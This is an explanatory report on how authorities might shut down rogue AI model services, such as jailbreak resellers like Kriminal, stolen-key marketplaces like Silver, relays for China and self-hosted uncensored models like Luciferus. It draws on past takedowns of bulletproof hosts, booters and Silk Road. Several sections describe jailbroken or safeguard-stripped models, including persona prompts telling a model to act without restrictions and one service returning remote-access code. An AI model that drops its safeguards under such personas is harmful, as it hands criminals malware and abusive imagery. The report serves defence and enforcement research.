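# Shutting down rogue AI model services: lessons from operations against bulletproof hosts, darknet markets and botnets

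## What is a rogue model service, and what does it need to stay online?

A model service, such as ChatGPT, runs an AI model on computers it owns or rents and returns the answers to users through a website or programming interface. A rogue model service does this in breach of a law, a licence or the model owner's terms, and its operators set it up so that authorities cannot easily close it. They may hide the servers, take payment in cryptocurrency, or settle in a country whose police ignore foreign requests.

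Nobody has yet fully tested ways to shut down a rogue model service, but police, companies and researchers have almost two decades of experience with other online businesses that resist closure: hosting firms that cater to criminals, drug markets on anonymity networks, networks of hijacked computers, and websites that sell attacks. Some of those operations worked, and many worked only for a while. How far their results apply to AI depends on both the model file and the hardware needed to run it. Anyone can copy the file at almost no cost, which suggests that a closed service will soon be back, but it might not return because the file is useless without scarce and expensive hardware.

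### Weights, inference and who holds the model

A stored AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts those numbers, which is a long and costly process. Inference means running the finished model on a question to get an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do this without the developer's help, but every answer takes computing time, so a service's running costs rise with its use.

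Many AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell only the answers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months, and warns that people can tamper with them after release. An operator can therefore try to train one further so that it refuses nothing. If the developer later withdraws the weights, existing copies will still work.

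A self-hosted service runs its own copy of the weights on hardware it owns or rents. A reseller has no model and passes its users' requests to someone else's service, with or without permission. A model company can cut off a reseller in any country by closing the accounts it uses, at least until the reseller opens new ones, but the company cannot cut off a self-hosted service this way.

### What "unlicensed" means in late 2026

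Running a model usually does not require a licence, so the word "unlicensed" is misleading. An operator can break quite different kinds of rules.

The model owner's terms are the easiest rules to break. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, read the terms of 62 services whose free access outsiders had repackaged. They found that 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution. Open-weight models have terms too. The OECD notes in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* that the licence determines who can access, use and share a model. A breach gives the owner grounds to close an account or sue, but on its own it seldom gives the police a reason to carry out a raid.

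Some services break a specific ban. The European Union now prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the version that negotiators agreed in May 2026 covers anyone who places a system on the EU market for that purpose, or without reasonable safety measures to stop it generating such material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* entry on the law.

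A general duty to hold a licence for a powerful model is still mostly a proposal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared European, American and British instruments triggered by computing power, and found that all of them count the computation used for training and none attaches a duty to inference. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious US bills on the most advanced models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release such a model. The other two would let the government block dangerous models without a full licensing system. On the evidence so far, none is close to a vote. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

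*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that America already licenses AI models in practice. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. The argument is fair for American developers, who need the government's goodwill for their next release, but much weaker for somebody abroad who runs a copied model and has no release to negotiate.

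### What every such service depends on

*Stress Testing the Booters*, a 2015 study, mapped the suppliers that websites selling attacks rely on for advertising, attack machinery, hosting and payment. It is a good precedent for studying a rogue model service, which needs somewhat more kinds of supplier.

- A model. A self-hosted service needs a copy of the weights, and a reseller needs working accounts with somebody else's service.
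- Accelerator chips. Graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips do the arithmetic of inference fast enough to serve many customers at once.
- A data centre or host. The chips need a building with power, cooling and a network connection, which the operator may own or may rent from a hosting firm.
- IP addresses and an upstream provider. An IP address is the number to which other computers send their traffic, and an upstream provider is a larger network that connects a smaller one to the rest of the internet.
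- A domain name or some other way for users to find the service. This might be a web address, a channel on a messaging app, or an address inside Tor, software that relays traffic through several computers to hide where each side is.
- A payment route. Customers need a way to pay, by card or in cryptocurrency, and a free service needs some other source of money for its chips and electricity.
- People. Somebody has to install the model, repair the machines, answer customers and collect the money.

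A chokepoint is a supplier that many services need and few can replace. How well an item on the list serves as a chokepoint depends largely on how fast an operator can replace it. Network identities are quick to replace. Each independently run network on the internet has an identifying number, which defenders sometimes use to block all traffic from a malicious network. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, warns that a criminal hosting firm can get a new number in two to five business days and move its addresses to it. Replacing a rack of accelerators should take longer, though how much longer depends on the model and the seller.

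### One request, from the customer to the chip

A customer who has bought credit types the service's domain name into a browser. The domain name system, the internet's directory, returns an IP address. The request then crosses several networks, the last of which belongs to the service's upstream provider, and reaches a machine.

The server that users connect to is often not the machine that runs the model, because operators like to put a front-end server or a protection company such as Cloudflare between themselves and the public. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Aftermath* that many attack-selling sites do this, and that it hides the real host from outsiders, but the protection company can reveal the host's location if it complies with a police request.

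Behind the front end, a rogue service follows steps similar to those Hou and colleagues describe for ordinary commercial services. The software checks the customer's login token, finds the account and looks up its remaining allowance. A self-hosted service then sends the question for inference to accelerators with the model's weights loaded in memory, perhaps in a different country from the front end. A reseller sends it over the internet to someone else's service. The answer returns by the same route, and the system charges the account for it.

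A takedown is any action that forces a service offline. Each kind breaks this chain in a different place and leaves the operator with different assets.

| Where the chain breaks | What happens | What the operator still has |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A processor closes the account | The whole service, but less income |
| Domain name | A registrar redirects visitors to a police notice | Model, machines and customer records |
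| Upstream provider | A carrier disconnects the network | Working machines that nobody can reach |
| Front-end server | Police or a landlord switch it off | The weights and the accelerators, if they are elsewhere |
| Accelerators | Police seize them, or a cloud company ends the rental | Any other copy of the weights |
| Accounts with a model company | The company closes them | A reseller's website and customers, with nothing to sell |
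| People | Police arrest the operators | Possibly everything, if a colleague takes over |

The last row has a recent example. Alexander Volosovik, a Russian who ran a well-known criminal hosting service under the name yalishanda, disappeared from his usual forums in April 2026, around the time a Moscow court put him under house arrest. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) followed 2,240 of his customers' domains. By June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those, about half of the original total, still ran through infrastructure that the firm attributes to him, though he was apparently no longer active.

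### Four older targets

Volosovik's business was a bulletproof host, a firm that rents out servers and promises to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Martin (2026) reported in *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that another, Virtualine, advertised hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities". Like a rogue model service, these firms need machines, addresses and a larger network that will carry their traffic. They could also supply such a service, but the products Intel 471 lists are virtual servers, domain names and proxies, which could support a front end but not run a large model at a useful speed. Many bulletproof hosts do not own their machines. CISA says they increasingly resell capacity they have leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which makes them hard to block without hurting innocent customers.

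A darknet market is a trading site that people can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor, and its customers usually pay in cryptocurrency. Like a model service, it depends on repeat customers who must be able to find it and must trust it with their money. A modest server is enough to run it, though, because the market handles listings and payments while independent sellers supply the goods. When the site closes, the sellers can take their stock elsewhere. A model service produces each answer itself, on demand, so it cannot separate its sales site so completely from the computers that run the model.

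A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that an operator controls through command servers. Those servers are a weak point, much like the front end of a model service, because the rest of the system is idle if instructions can't get through. The owners of the hijacked devices unknowingly pay for the hardware and electricity, and the operator can replace lost machines by infecting more. Serving a large model, by contrast, takes fewer but more powerful machines, which somebody has to buy or rent.

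The closest relative of a rogue model service is probably the booter, a website that sells attacks which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Vu and colleagues found subscriptions from a few dollars, or around $20 for unlimited monthly use, and customers who need almost no technical skill. Some booters own no attack machinery and send their orders to a larger booter through a programming interface, as a reseller of AI answers does. But a booter can get most of its power from other people's misconfigured computers, by sending them small packets that trigger much larger replies to the victim. A rogue model service has no comparable way to multiply inference. Running a booter is also illegal in most countries, whereas much of what a rogue model service sells could be ordinary help with code or homework.

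### What a takedown is for

Authorities attack a service to end it, reduce its use, or identify its operators or customers. One operation can pursue all of these aims. In December 2024, police seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action, according to Vu and colleagues. Often an operation serves only some of these aims. When the FBI seized Virtualine's domain in October 2026, the Justice Department named no operators and announced no charges, Martin reported. The aims can also conflict, because an investigator who wants names may prefer that a service stay open. After the darknet market AlphaBay closed, many of its users moved to another market, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server. Britain's National Crime Agency used a similar deception for a different purpose, setting up fake booters to make customers trust real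 ones less.

Ending a service and reducing its use are separate aims that need different measures. The natural measure for ending a service is return time, from the takedown to the first successful reappearance. To measure a reduction in use, researchers count visits, sales or attacks, and they have to allow for displacement, the movement of users or operators to another service. If a site returns the next day with a tenth of its visitors, the takedown has greatly reduced the site's use without ending the service.

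The right measure depends on the harm. Vu and colleagues describe booter attacks as "high-volume but low-value" crime. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes, and booters carry out hundreds of thousands a year. Some do serious damage, but the total harm rises and falls roughly with the number of attacks. A takedown that drives away four in five customers therefore prevents most of the harm, provided they do not go elsewhere. The same reasoning would apply to a model service whose customers mainly write spam or make fake nude pictures.

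It is much less suitable where one customer could do enormous damage. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A rogue service might offer a comparable model with the safeguards removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has 10,000 users, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing and able to carry out a biological attack. The chance that at least one user is willing and able is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If a takedown removes nine in ten users at random, that chance falls to about 10%.

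That is a large improvement, but the number is still alarming for a catastrophe. The calculation is also too optimistic, because users do not leave at random. Someone who wanted a cheap essay will give up when the bookmark stops working, while someone with a serious plan to do harm will probably search for the new address, pay more and put up with delays. If the dangerous customer is among the tenth who stay, losing the other nine-tenths reduces the risk very little. The risk then depends on how long the service is offline and whether anyone else offers the same model in the meantime.

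## Which services of this kind exist, and what happened when they were attacked?

Several kinds of rogue model service are already operating, some with public price lists. Attacks on them are much less well documented, so there is little evidence yet of what a takedown achieves. The most detailed account is of a network that Microsoft took to court in December 2024.

Researchers often sort these services by how the model came to answer forbidden questions. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, distinguishes models without safeguards, models that criminals designed for themselves, and legitimate models that have been jailbroken, meaning prompted in a way that bypasses their safeguards. For a takedown, it is more useful to sort services by whose computers run the model, because whoever operates those computers can refuse to keep running it.

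| Type of service | Whose computers run the model | Who pays for the inference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak reseller | A legitimate AI company's | The reseller, as an ordinary customer | Kriminal |
| Reseller of stolen access | A legitimate AI company's, or a careless firm's | The victim of the theft | Storm-2139, Silver, probably Jet Night |
| Grey-market relay | A legitimate AI company's | Usually the relay's operator, through pooled accounts | Relays for users in China |
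| Self-hosted service | The operator's own, or rented ones | The operator | Possibly Luciferus |

One business can draw on several of these sources, and outsiders often cannot tell which it uses. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix examined a service called DarkGPT in the first half of 2026 and could not determine whether it ran its own modified model or sent customers' questions to someone else's.

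### What lies under the brand names

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic survey of malicious services built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dated November 2022 to October 2023, and searched for 145 keywords. Only 25 listings offered such services, and these led the researchers to 14 commercial ones. Their full sample of 212 also included 198 projects open to the public.

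The researchers obtained copies of nine services, paying for seven, to find out which model each one used. They read the source code when the seller provided it, and monitored the traffic when the service ran on a website. They counted eight underlying models across the whole sample. The services abused OpenAI's models most often. BadGPT and XXXGPT, for example, both ran on GPT-3.5. FreedomGPT appeared to use a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 without safeguards.

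The label "uncensored" did not reliably show where a service's model ran. Lin and colleagues classed Evil-GPT and WolfGPT as services built on uncensored models, but the code of both called older OpenAI models over the internet. OpenAI could have cut off either service by closing an account.

Some sellers cheated their customers. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised on their websites to email access once a cryptocurrency payment cleared, but the researchers paid and received nothing. WormGPT still took in more than $28,000 in two months. Counting advertisements therefore overstates the number of working services, and police who seized one of these sites might stop a fraud without taking any AI model offline.

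The operators were also under very little pressure. Some displayed demonstration copies on Poe, Quora's platform for AI applications, although Poe's rules forbid it. The copies went unchecked while the researchers watched, from July 2023 to March 2024. The survey is good evidence of what these businesses consisted of, but it contains almost nothing on how they would have coped with an attack.

Researchers later found new suppliers using similar brands. Cato Networks, a security company, traced several tools sold under the WormGPT name to models from Mistral and xAI, CyberScoop reported. Cato also examined Nytheon AI, a dark web service that combined several legitimate models behind one chat window, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. ReliaQuest reviewed criminal forums and concluded that most people there are not trying to build an AI hacking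 platform from scratch, because existing models are cheaper and more reliable.

A leak has since shown how one such business worked. In *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant described a study of the service's source code by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The code contained an open-weight Mistral model that retold public articles on cybersecurity, with instructions to act as an AI without restrictions. The advertised port scanner and virus generator did not exist.

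If that service is typical, closing it would deprive customers of little, because they could get the same answers from a model anyone can download. The case for attacking a reseller is stronger when it sells something customers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a leading closed model with its safeguards defeated.

### Kriminal: a paying customer

Kriminal claims to sell roughly that. The security company ThreatDown analyzed the service in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* and found that it had no model or infrastructure of its own. The site's front-end code, which every visitor's browser downloads, named the suppliers and listed the web pages where the operators topped up their credit.

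Most of Kriminal's answers came from Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. For specialised tasks, Kriminal reached Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models. Google Cloud hosted the site behind Cloudflare, another firm supplied web search, and a cryptocurrency processor handled the checkout. The operators also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, though ThreatDown could not tell from the code how they obtained it.

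Kriminal's operators had advertised it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". When ThreatDown prompted the service to drop its persona and name its model, its reply named Grok 4. Chatbots' answers to such questions are unreliable, and the code listed versions of Grok 3, but both models come from xAI.

Kriminal's plans cost from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Even if those figures are accurate, Kriminal was a small business when ThreatDown looked at it.

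ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is resilient because it rents everything. Cloudflare can see the traffic and the payment processor can see the payments, but neither knows what they are for. Acting against Kriminal means filing "a dozen separate abuse-desk tickets", each covering a fragment of the business, because there is no single criminal host to raid.

Kriminal has several suppliers, but it depends on some more than others. Losing web search would make the product slightly worse, but Kriminal would have nothing to sell without the inference that xAI provides. xAI is also better placed than the other suppliers to recognise the service, because it receives the customers' questions. ThreatDown found that Kriminal adds the same block of instructions to every request, which xAI could look for.

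Even if an AI company recognised and closed the operators' account, that would not keep them out for long. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes middlemen who take cryptocurrency without checking identity and fund an account for the buyer at a legitimate AI company. The operators can replace a closed account cheaply, and the AI company doesn't have their real names to pursue them.

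ThreatDown described no supplier cutting off Kriminal, so there is no return time to report. When SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) covered the findings on 19 August, the site still had a public price page and appeared in Google's search results.

### Silver and Jet Night: someone else pays

Other resellers steal inference instead of paying for it. In 2024, the cloud-security company Sysdig documented an early case in which attackers used stolen cloud credentials to access Claude. This could have cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig's later report, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), found that some thieves only wanted free use, while others sold access to people whom AI companies had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries.

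By the start of 2026 this trade had a supply chain. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, described one that they had observed for the company Pillar Security. They set up honeypots, decoy machines that look like badly protected AI servers, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December and January. The chain had three stages:

- Automated scanners searched the internet for AI servers that would answer anyone who connected.
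- A validator tested each server to see which models it offered and how good the answers were. The tests usually came two to eight hours after a public scan had found the machine.
- A marketplace called Silver resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on the messaging apps Discord and Telegram and took cryptocurrency and PayPal.

By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find ways into companies' internal systems, so the 35,000 sessions do not measure Silver's own activity. The link to Silver rests on better evidence, including shared infrastructure and an administrator's page where the operator greets visitors under the alias Hecker.

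Silver used a bulletproof host in the Netherlands, within reach of a capable police force that has worked on several of the best-known takedowns of criminal sites. But the inference ran on the computers of AI companies and careless businesses, so a raid on the host would have removed the shop without affecting the computers that supplied it. Cohen and Fogel reported no raid, and Silver was still operating when they published on 28 January 2026.

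Jet Night appears to work in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, brought the service to notice. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), it sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes, but has not proved, that it runs on stolen keys, the secret strings an AI company uses to identify which customer to bill.

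Google found that the criminals behind such services divide the work. Some break into cloud accounts, and others run gateways that "proxy, aggregate and resell" the access (report quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). The gateways pool many keys, meter each subscriber's use and hide where requests come from.

Theft is a plausible explanation for Jet Night's price. Google saw one victim incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, which is what nearly 1,700 Jet Night subscribers would pay in a month. But a flat fee can also be profitable if most subscribers hardly use the service, so the price alone is not proof of theft.

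An AI company or cloud company can revoke a stolen key as soon as somebody notices the theft, but that may be too late to save the victim much money. One attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Revoking the key may also fail to shut the attacker out. David notes that attackers who get into a cloud account create more accounts and keys, and that in several incidents they switched on AI services the victim had never used. The owner has to remove the intruder from the whole account, because the new keys still work after the stolen one is revoked.

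### Relays for users in barred regions

Several American AI companies do not serve users in China, and a large grey market now supplies those users through relays, or "transfer stations". A relay is a server that pools many accounts held with AI companies and issues its own keys to customers. The AI company receives requests from the relay and cannot easily tell who sent them or from where.

SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence firm, found professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the users. They may ask ordinary questions, and the breach is usually of the model owner's terms. Some suppliers to the trade go further. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that open accounts in bulk, supply phone numbers to pass sign-up checks or create false identities. It also describes transactions involving stolen credit cards.

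In September 2026 the network-intelligence company Team Cymru published a count of the relays, which reports gave as both 10,800 and 80,000. Both figures come from the same search. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, explains that the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the total later passed 80,000. These are counts of servers, and neither measures the size of the business, because one operator may run many servers and several customers may share one. The increase also does not show that the trade grew sevenfold, because a longer search finds more of the relays that already existed.

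The first 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks, and the largest hosting provider had about 11% of them. Persuading that provider to act would therefore leave most relays running, and its customers could move to another network. Nearly all the relays ran one of two related open-source programs, which let newcomers start a relay quickly but may also help investigators recognise one.

Some of the traffic looked too heavy to come from a few students. Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they received. Markovic reports that such volumes could fit large-scale automated querying, perhaps to distil the model (use its answers to train a cheaper one). Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it could not confirm this.

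Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which can use them to find and close the accounts behind each relay. This does more damage than blocking the address alone. The most useful measurement of this market would be how many relays went offline as a result and for how long, but Team Cymru had not yet published one.

A personal blog by gogoduck912 claims that the relay trade is already collapsing, partly because of pressure from Anthropic's lawyers. Some large resellers may be in trouble, but researchers were able to find 80,000 servers in this market, so evidently many people were willing to run one.

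### Luciferus and the self-hosted services

Self-hosting should be the most attractive arrangement for an operator who can afford the hardware, since no model company can cut the service off. It is also the hardest arrangement for outsiders to confirm.

Luciferus is the best recent example. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on a criminal forum on 24 August. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Sophos could not verify this and judged, with low confidence, that the model was a version of Qwen, a family of models with mostly public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

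The hosting is even less certain. The service appeared to Sophos to use a local model without safeguards rather than a jailbroken commercial one, but Sophos did not identify the computers or the company that housed them. The seller also offered a private model with dedicated computing power for a single buyer. That offer is equally consistent with an operator who controls some accelerators, one who rents them from a cloud company when an order comes in, or one who has none and hopes to collect a deposit.

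Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control another person's computer remotely, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test shows that the model answered the request but not how capable it is. Luciferus cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum, but about $22 to $47 on the service's own website.

Other services may belong to this type. In September 2025 the security company Resecurity identified DIG AI, a darknet chatbot. Its report *DIG AI* (2025) described rising use among criminals by the end of that year. A darknet address hides a service's front end, but the model may run anywhere. The seller of another tool, APEX AI, advertises it as self-hosted, but Red Sky Alliance reports that Trellix did not independently confirm every one of the seller's claims.

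A service that uses an open-weight model may not host the model itself. Kriminal's operators paid per request to use Llama through OpenRouter. Meta could not have withdrawn the model, since its weights are public, but OpenRouter could have closed their account, and so could the company that ran the model on its machines. Investigators who identify an open-weight model therefore still have to find out who is running it.

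### Microsoft against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for an international network that resold stolen access to AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members collected customers' credentials that had leaked onto public sites and used them to enter the customers' accounts. They altered the services' behaviour and resold the access, with instructions for producing forbidden material such as fake sexual images of celebrities.

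Some members of the network, whom Microsoft calls creators, wrote the tools. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. Someone later alleged in an email to Microsoft's lawyers that one proxy server had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was accusing rivals and may well have exaggerated.

Microsoft could revoke the stolen credentials, but it did not know who was using them, and more would leak. In December 2024 it filed a civil lawsuit in the Eastern District of Virginia against ten unidentified people, using the placeholder name John Doe, as American courts allow. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website it described as instrumental to the operation without police having to arrest anyone first.

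After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members discussed the case in channels that Microsoft was monitoring. They speculated about which members were the John Does, and some revealed what they said was another member's real name. Others published names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else.

The lawsuit had thus become a way to gather evidence. In February, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it described as the main developers of the tools. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing referrals to prosecutors in America and abroad.

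The operation seems to have done well at one aim of a takedown, identifying the operators. But they are spread across several countries, which limits what could follow. Britain cooperates closely with American prosecutors, while Iran does not, and a civil judgment from Virginia would be very hard to enforce there.

It is much less clear whether the service came back. Microsoft said that the seizure had effectively disrupted the group's ability to operate and would deter its members, though it also wrote that "no disruption is complete in one day". It published no count of users or requests before and after the seizure, and did not say whether the group had opened another site. The panic in the chat channels is good evidence that members feared being identified, but it does little to show that their customers lost access, particularly since Microsoft, which supplied the account, was also the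 plaintiff.

It is unclear from the announcement whether the criminal referrals led to charges. The Storm-2139 case shows only that a model's host can use a civil court to seize a reseller's website and identify some of its operators within about three months. Until someone measures the network's traffic after January 2025, we can't tell whether or how quickly it recovered.

In a second action, the Manhattan District Attorney seized 12 deepfake websites in September 2026. A deepfake site may run a model that turns a customer's photograph into a fake nude, or it may only host pictures that people made elsewhere. Seizing a site that only hosts pictures can protect the people in them, but it doesn't stop a model from running. The seizure is therefore relevant to rogue model services only for any sites that generated images themselves.

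### What a model owner can cut off

None of these cases has a measured return time, but they show that closing accounts works against every reseller of a closed model, including those that use stolen keys or a bulletproof host. A cloud company that supplies the model, rather than the model's owner, may have to close the accounts.

How much closing accounts achieves depends on how quickly the AI company finds them and how quickly the reseller replaces them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service runs on a single account, which the company closes after ten days and the reseller takes one day to replace. The service is then online for 10 of every 11 days, or about 91% of the time. If the company closes each account after one day instead, the service is online half the time.

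Pooling accounts makes even fast detection less effective. If a reseller holds five accounts, and each is closed half the time, independently of the others, all five are closed at once only (1/2)^5 of the time, or about 3%. The service would be slower when some accounts were missing but would seldom disappear. If the model owner can link the accounts, for example through a shared payment source or the same text recurring in their requests, it can close all five together. Finding these links probably helps the owner more than closing each account a little sooner.

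Silver was a reseller that offered models from more than 30 providers, so one company could remove its own models without shutting Silver down. The other providers would have to act too. Some of what Silver sold may have run on private businesses' exposed servers, and only those businesses could cut off that access.

Revoking accounts to stop relays can cut off people who have done nothing wrong, a problem that does not arise with Kriminal. Many of a relay's users want help with ordinary work, and the AI company may have trouble telling a pooled account from a busy legitimate customer. A stricter check will close more relays but also lock out more of these people.

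None of these measures works against a service that runs its own copy of an open-weight model. If Sophos is right that Luciferus runs its own copy of Qwen, Alibaba could at most sue the operator for breaching Qwen's licence, and only if it could find them.

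## How have hidden services and their operators been found?

An AI company can close a reseller's accounts without knowing who the reseller is or where its computers are. To shut down a self-hosted service, authorities usually have to find the machines, the operators or both. Police have done this mostly with darknet markets, and court cases have made some of their methods public. They generally identified operators through ordinary mistakes the operators made, but it is often less clear how they located the servers.

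### What Tor hides

A website inside Tor, known as a hidden service, never gives visitors its IP address. Its server first connects to a few Tor relays, which are computers run mostly by volunteers, and publishes a list of these relays in a directory. A visitor's browser picks another relay as a meeting point and tells the server about it through one of the listed relays. Both sides then connect to the meeting point, each through its own chain of relays, so neither side learns the other's address and no single relay knows both.

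Whoever runs the first relay in the server's chain, known as the guard, can see the server's IP address. Attackers who target the network itself generally try to control or identify the guard.

Investigators often don't need such an attack, because Tor protects only the traffic that goes through it. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (2014), a former FBI agent explains that a badly configured program on a server can reveal the server's real address. Tor also can't hide a name that an operator once typed into a public forum.

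### Silk Road: finding the man

Silk Road, the first large darknet market, opened in 2011 under an operator who later called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. Investigators in Maryland suspected two men of running it but abandoned the theory, according to the appeal court's opinion in *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017). A rival investigation in New York identified the operator as Ross Ulbricht.

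Gary Alford, a tax investigator, found the decisive lead to Silk Road's operator, Ross Ulbricht, by searching Google, according to Sophos' *Silk Road founder was tracked down by a Googling tax agent* (2015). One of the earliest public mentions of the market was a forum post in which a user called altoid asked whether anyone had seen it yet. In June 2013, Alford read everything else altoid had written. According to the New York Times, quoted in emptywheel's *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions about Silk Road*, altoid had deleted a request for programming help, but another user's reply preserved it, including an email address in Ulbricht's name.

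Other evidence also pointed to Ulbricht. Someone had used his name and email address to ask on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, how to connect to a Tor hidden service. Less than a minute later, the username changed to "frosty". Investigators later found matching code on a Silk Road server, according to the press report reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security* (2013). PBS NewsHour's *The Web's biggest illegal drug marketplace is shut down by the FBI* (2013) reported that agents questioned Ulbricht in July 2013 about an intercepted package of nine fake identity documents.

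Some clues were much weaker. An undercover agent recalled in *I helped catch Silk Road boss Ross Ulbricht* that a misconfigured setting showed the operator's computer was on Pacific Time. That matched Ulbricht's location in San Francisco, but tens of millions of other people share that time zone, so the clue was useful only alongside evidence that pointed to one person.

Investigators then had to show that Ulbricht was Dread Pirate Roberts. In September 2013 they obtained court orders that let them record which IP addresses his home devices contacted, but not what he wrote. Tarbell says they compared when Ulbricht was online with when Dread Pirate Roberts was active.

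Ulbricht's arrest depended on an insider. Agents had persuaded low-level Silk Road staff to cooperate and taken over their accounts. One of them, Jared Der-Yeghiayan, used the account of a support worker called Cirrus. On 1 October, after colleagues watched Ulbricht enter a public library, Der-Yeghiayan asked the site's operator, Dread Pirate Roberts, to look at some flagged messages. When the operator logged in to do so, Der-Yeghiayan signalled for the arrest. Ulbricht's laptop was open on the same chat.

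Inside access also gave investigators opportunities to steal. Lynch describes how two agents on the Maryland investigation, Carl Force and Shaun Bridges, used it to enrich themselves. Force sold the operator purported inside information about the investigation. He also tried to extort $250,000 from him by threatening to identify him, using the name of one of the wrong suspects. Both agents later pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the case.

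### Silk Road: finding the server

The FBI's account of how it located Silk Road's server is still disputed. Tarbell swore that in early June 2013 he and a colleague typed entries into the market's login page and examined the data packets it returned. Some, he said, carried a source address that didn't belong to any known Tor relay. When he entered that address into an ordinary browser, he said, he saw the login page's CAPTCHA, the distorted characters that visitors copy to prove they are human.

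Public registration records linked the address to a data centre in Iceland. The American authorities asked Iceland for help on 12 June. Icelandic police found a very large volume of Tor traffic to the server, obtained a local court order and secretly copied the server's contents on 23 July.

Ulbricht's lawyers then examined the copy. Horowitz (2014) argued in *Declaration of Joshua J Horowitz* that the CAPTCHA story was impossible, because a configuration file made the server accept market traffic only from itself and a separate front-end server. The server would therefore have refused Tarbell's browser. The government's only record from the time was 19 lines of the server's log from 11 June. They showed requests for phpMyAdmin, a common database tool, and none for the market's login page. The FBI had kept no recording of the packets.

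Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher in Berkeley, read the files the same way in KrebsOnSecurity (2014). He added that a visit to the phpMyAdmin page would not explain how the FBI found the server, because the agents must already have known the address. Cubrilovic also found, in *Analyzing the FBI's Explanation of How They Located Silk Road*, that the FBI's story did not match how hidden services work. A more likely explanation, quoted in *FBI's account of locating Silk Road's server disputed by researchers* (Help Net Security), is that the FBI found a security flaw or information leak in the login page, as other people had before.

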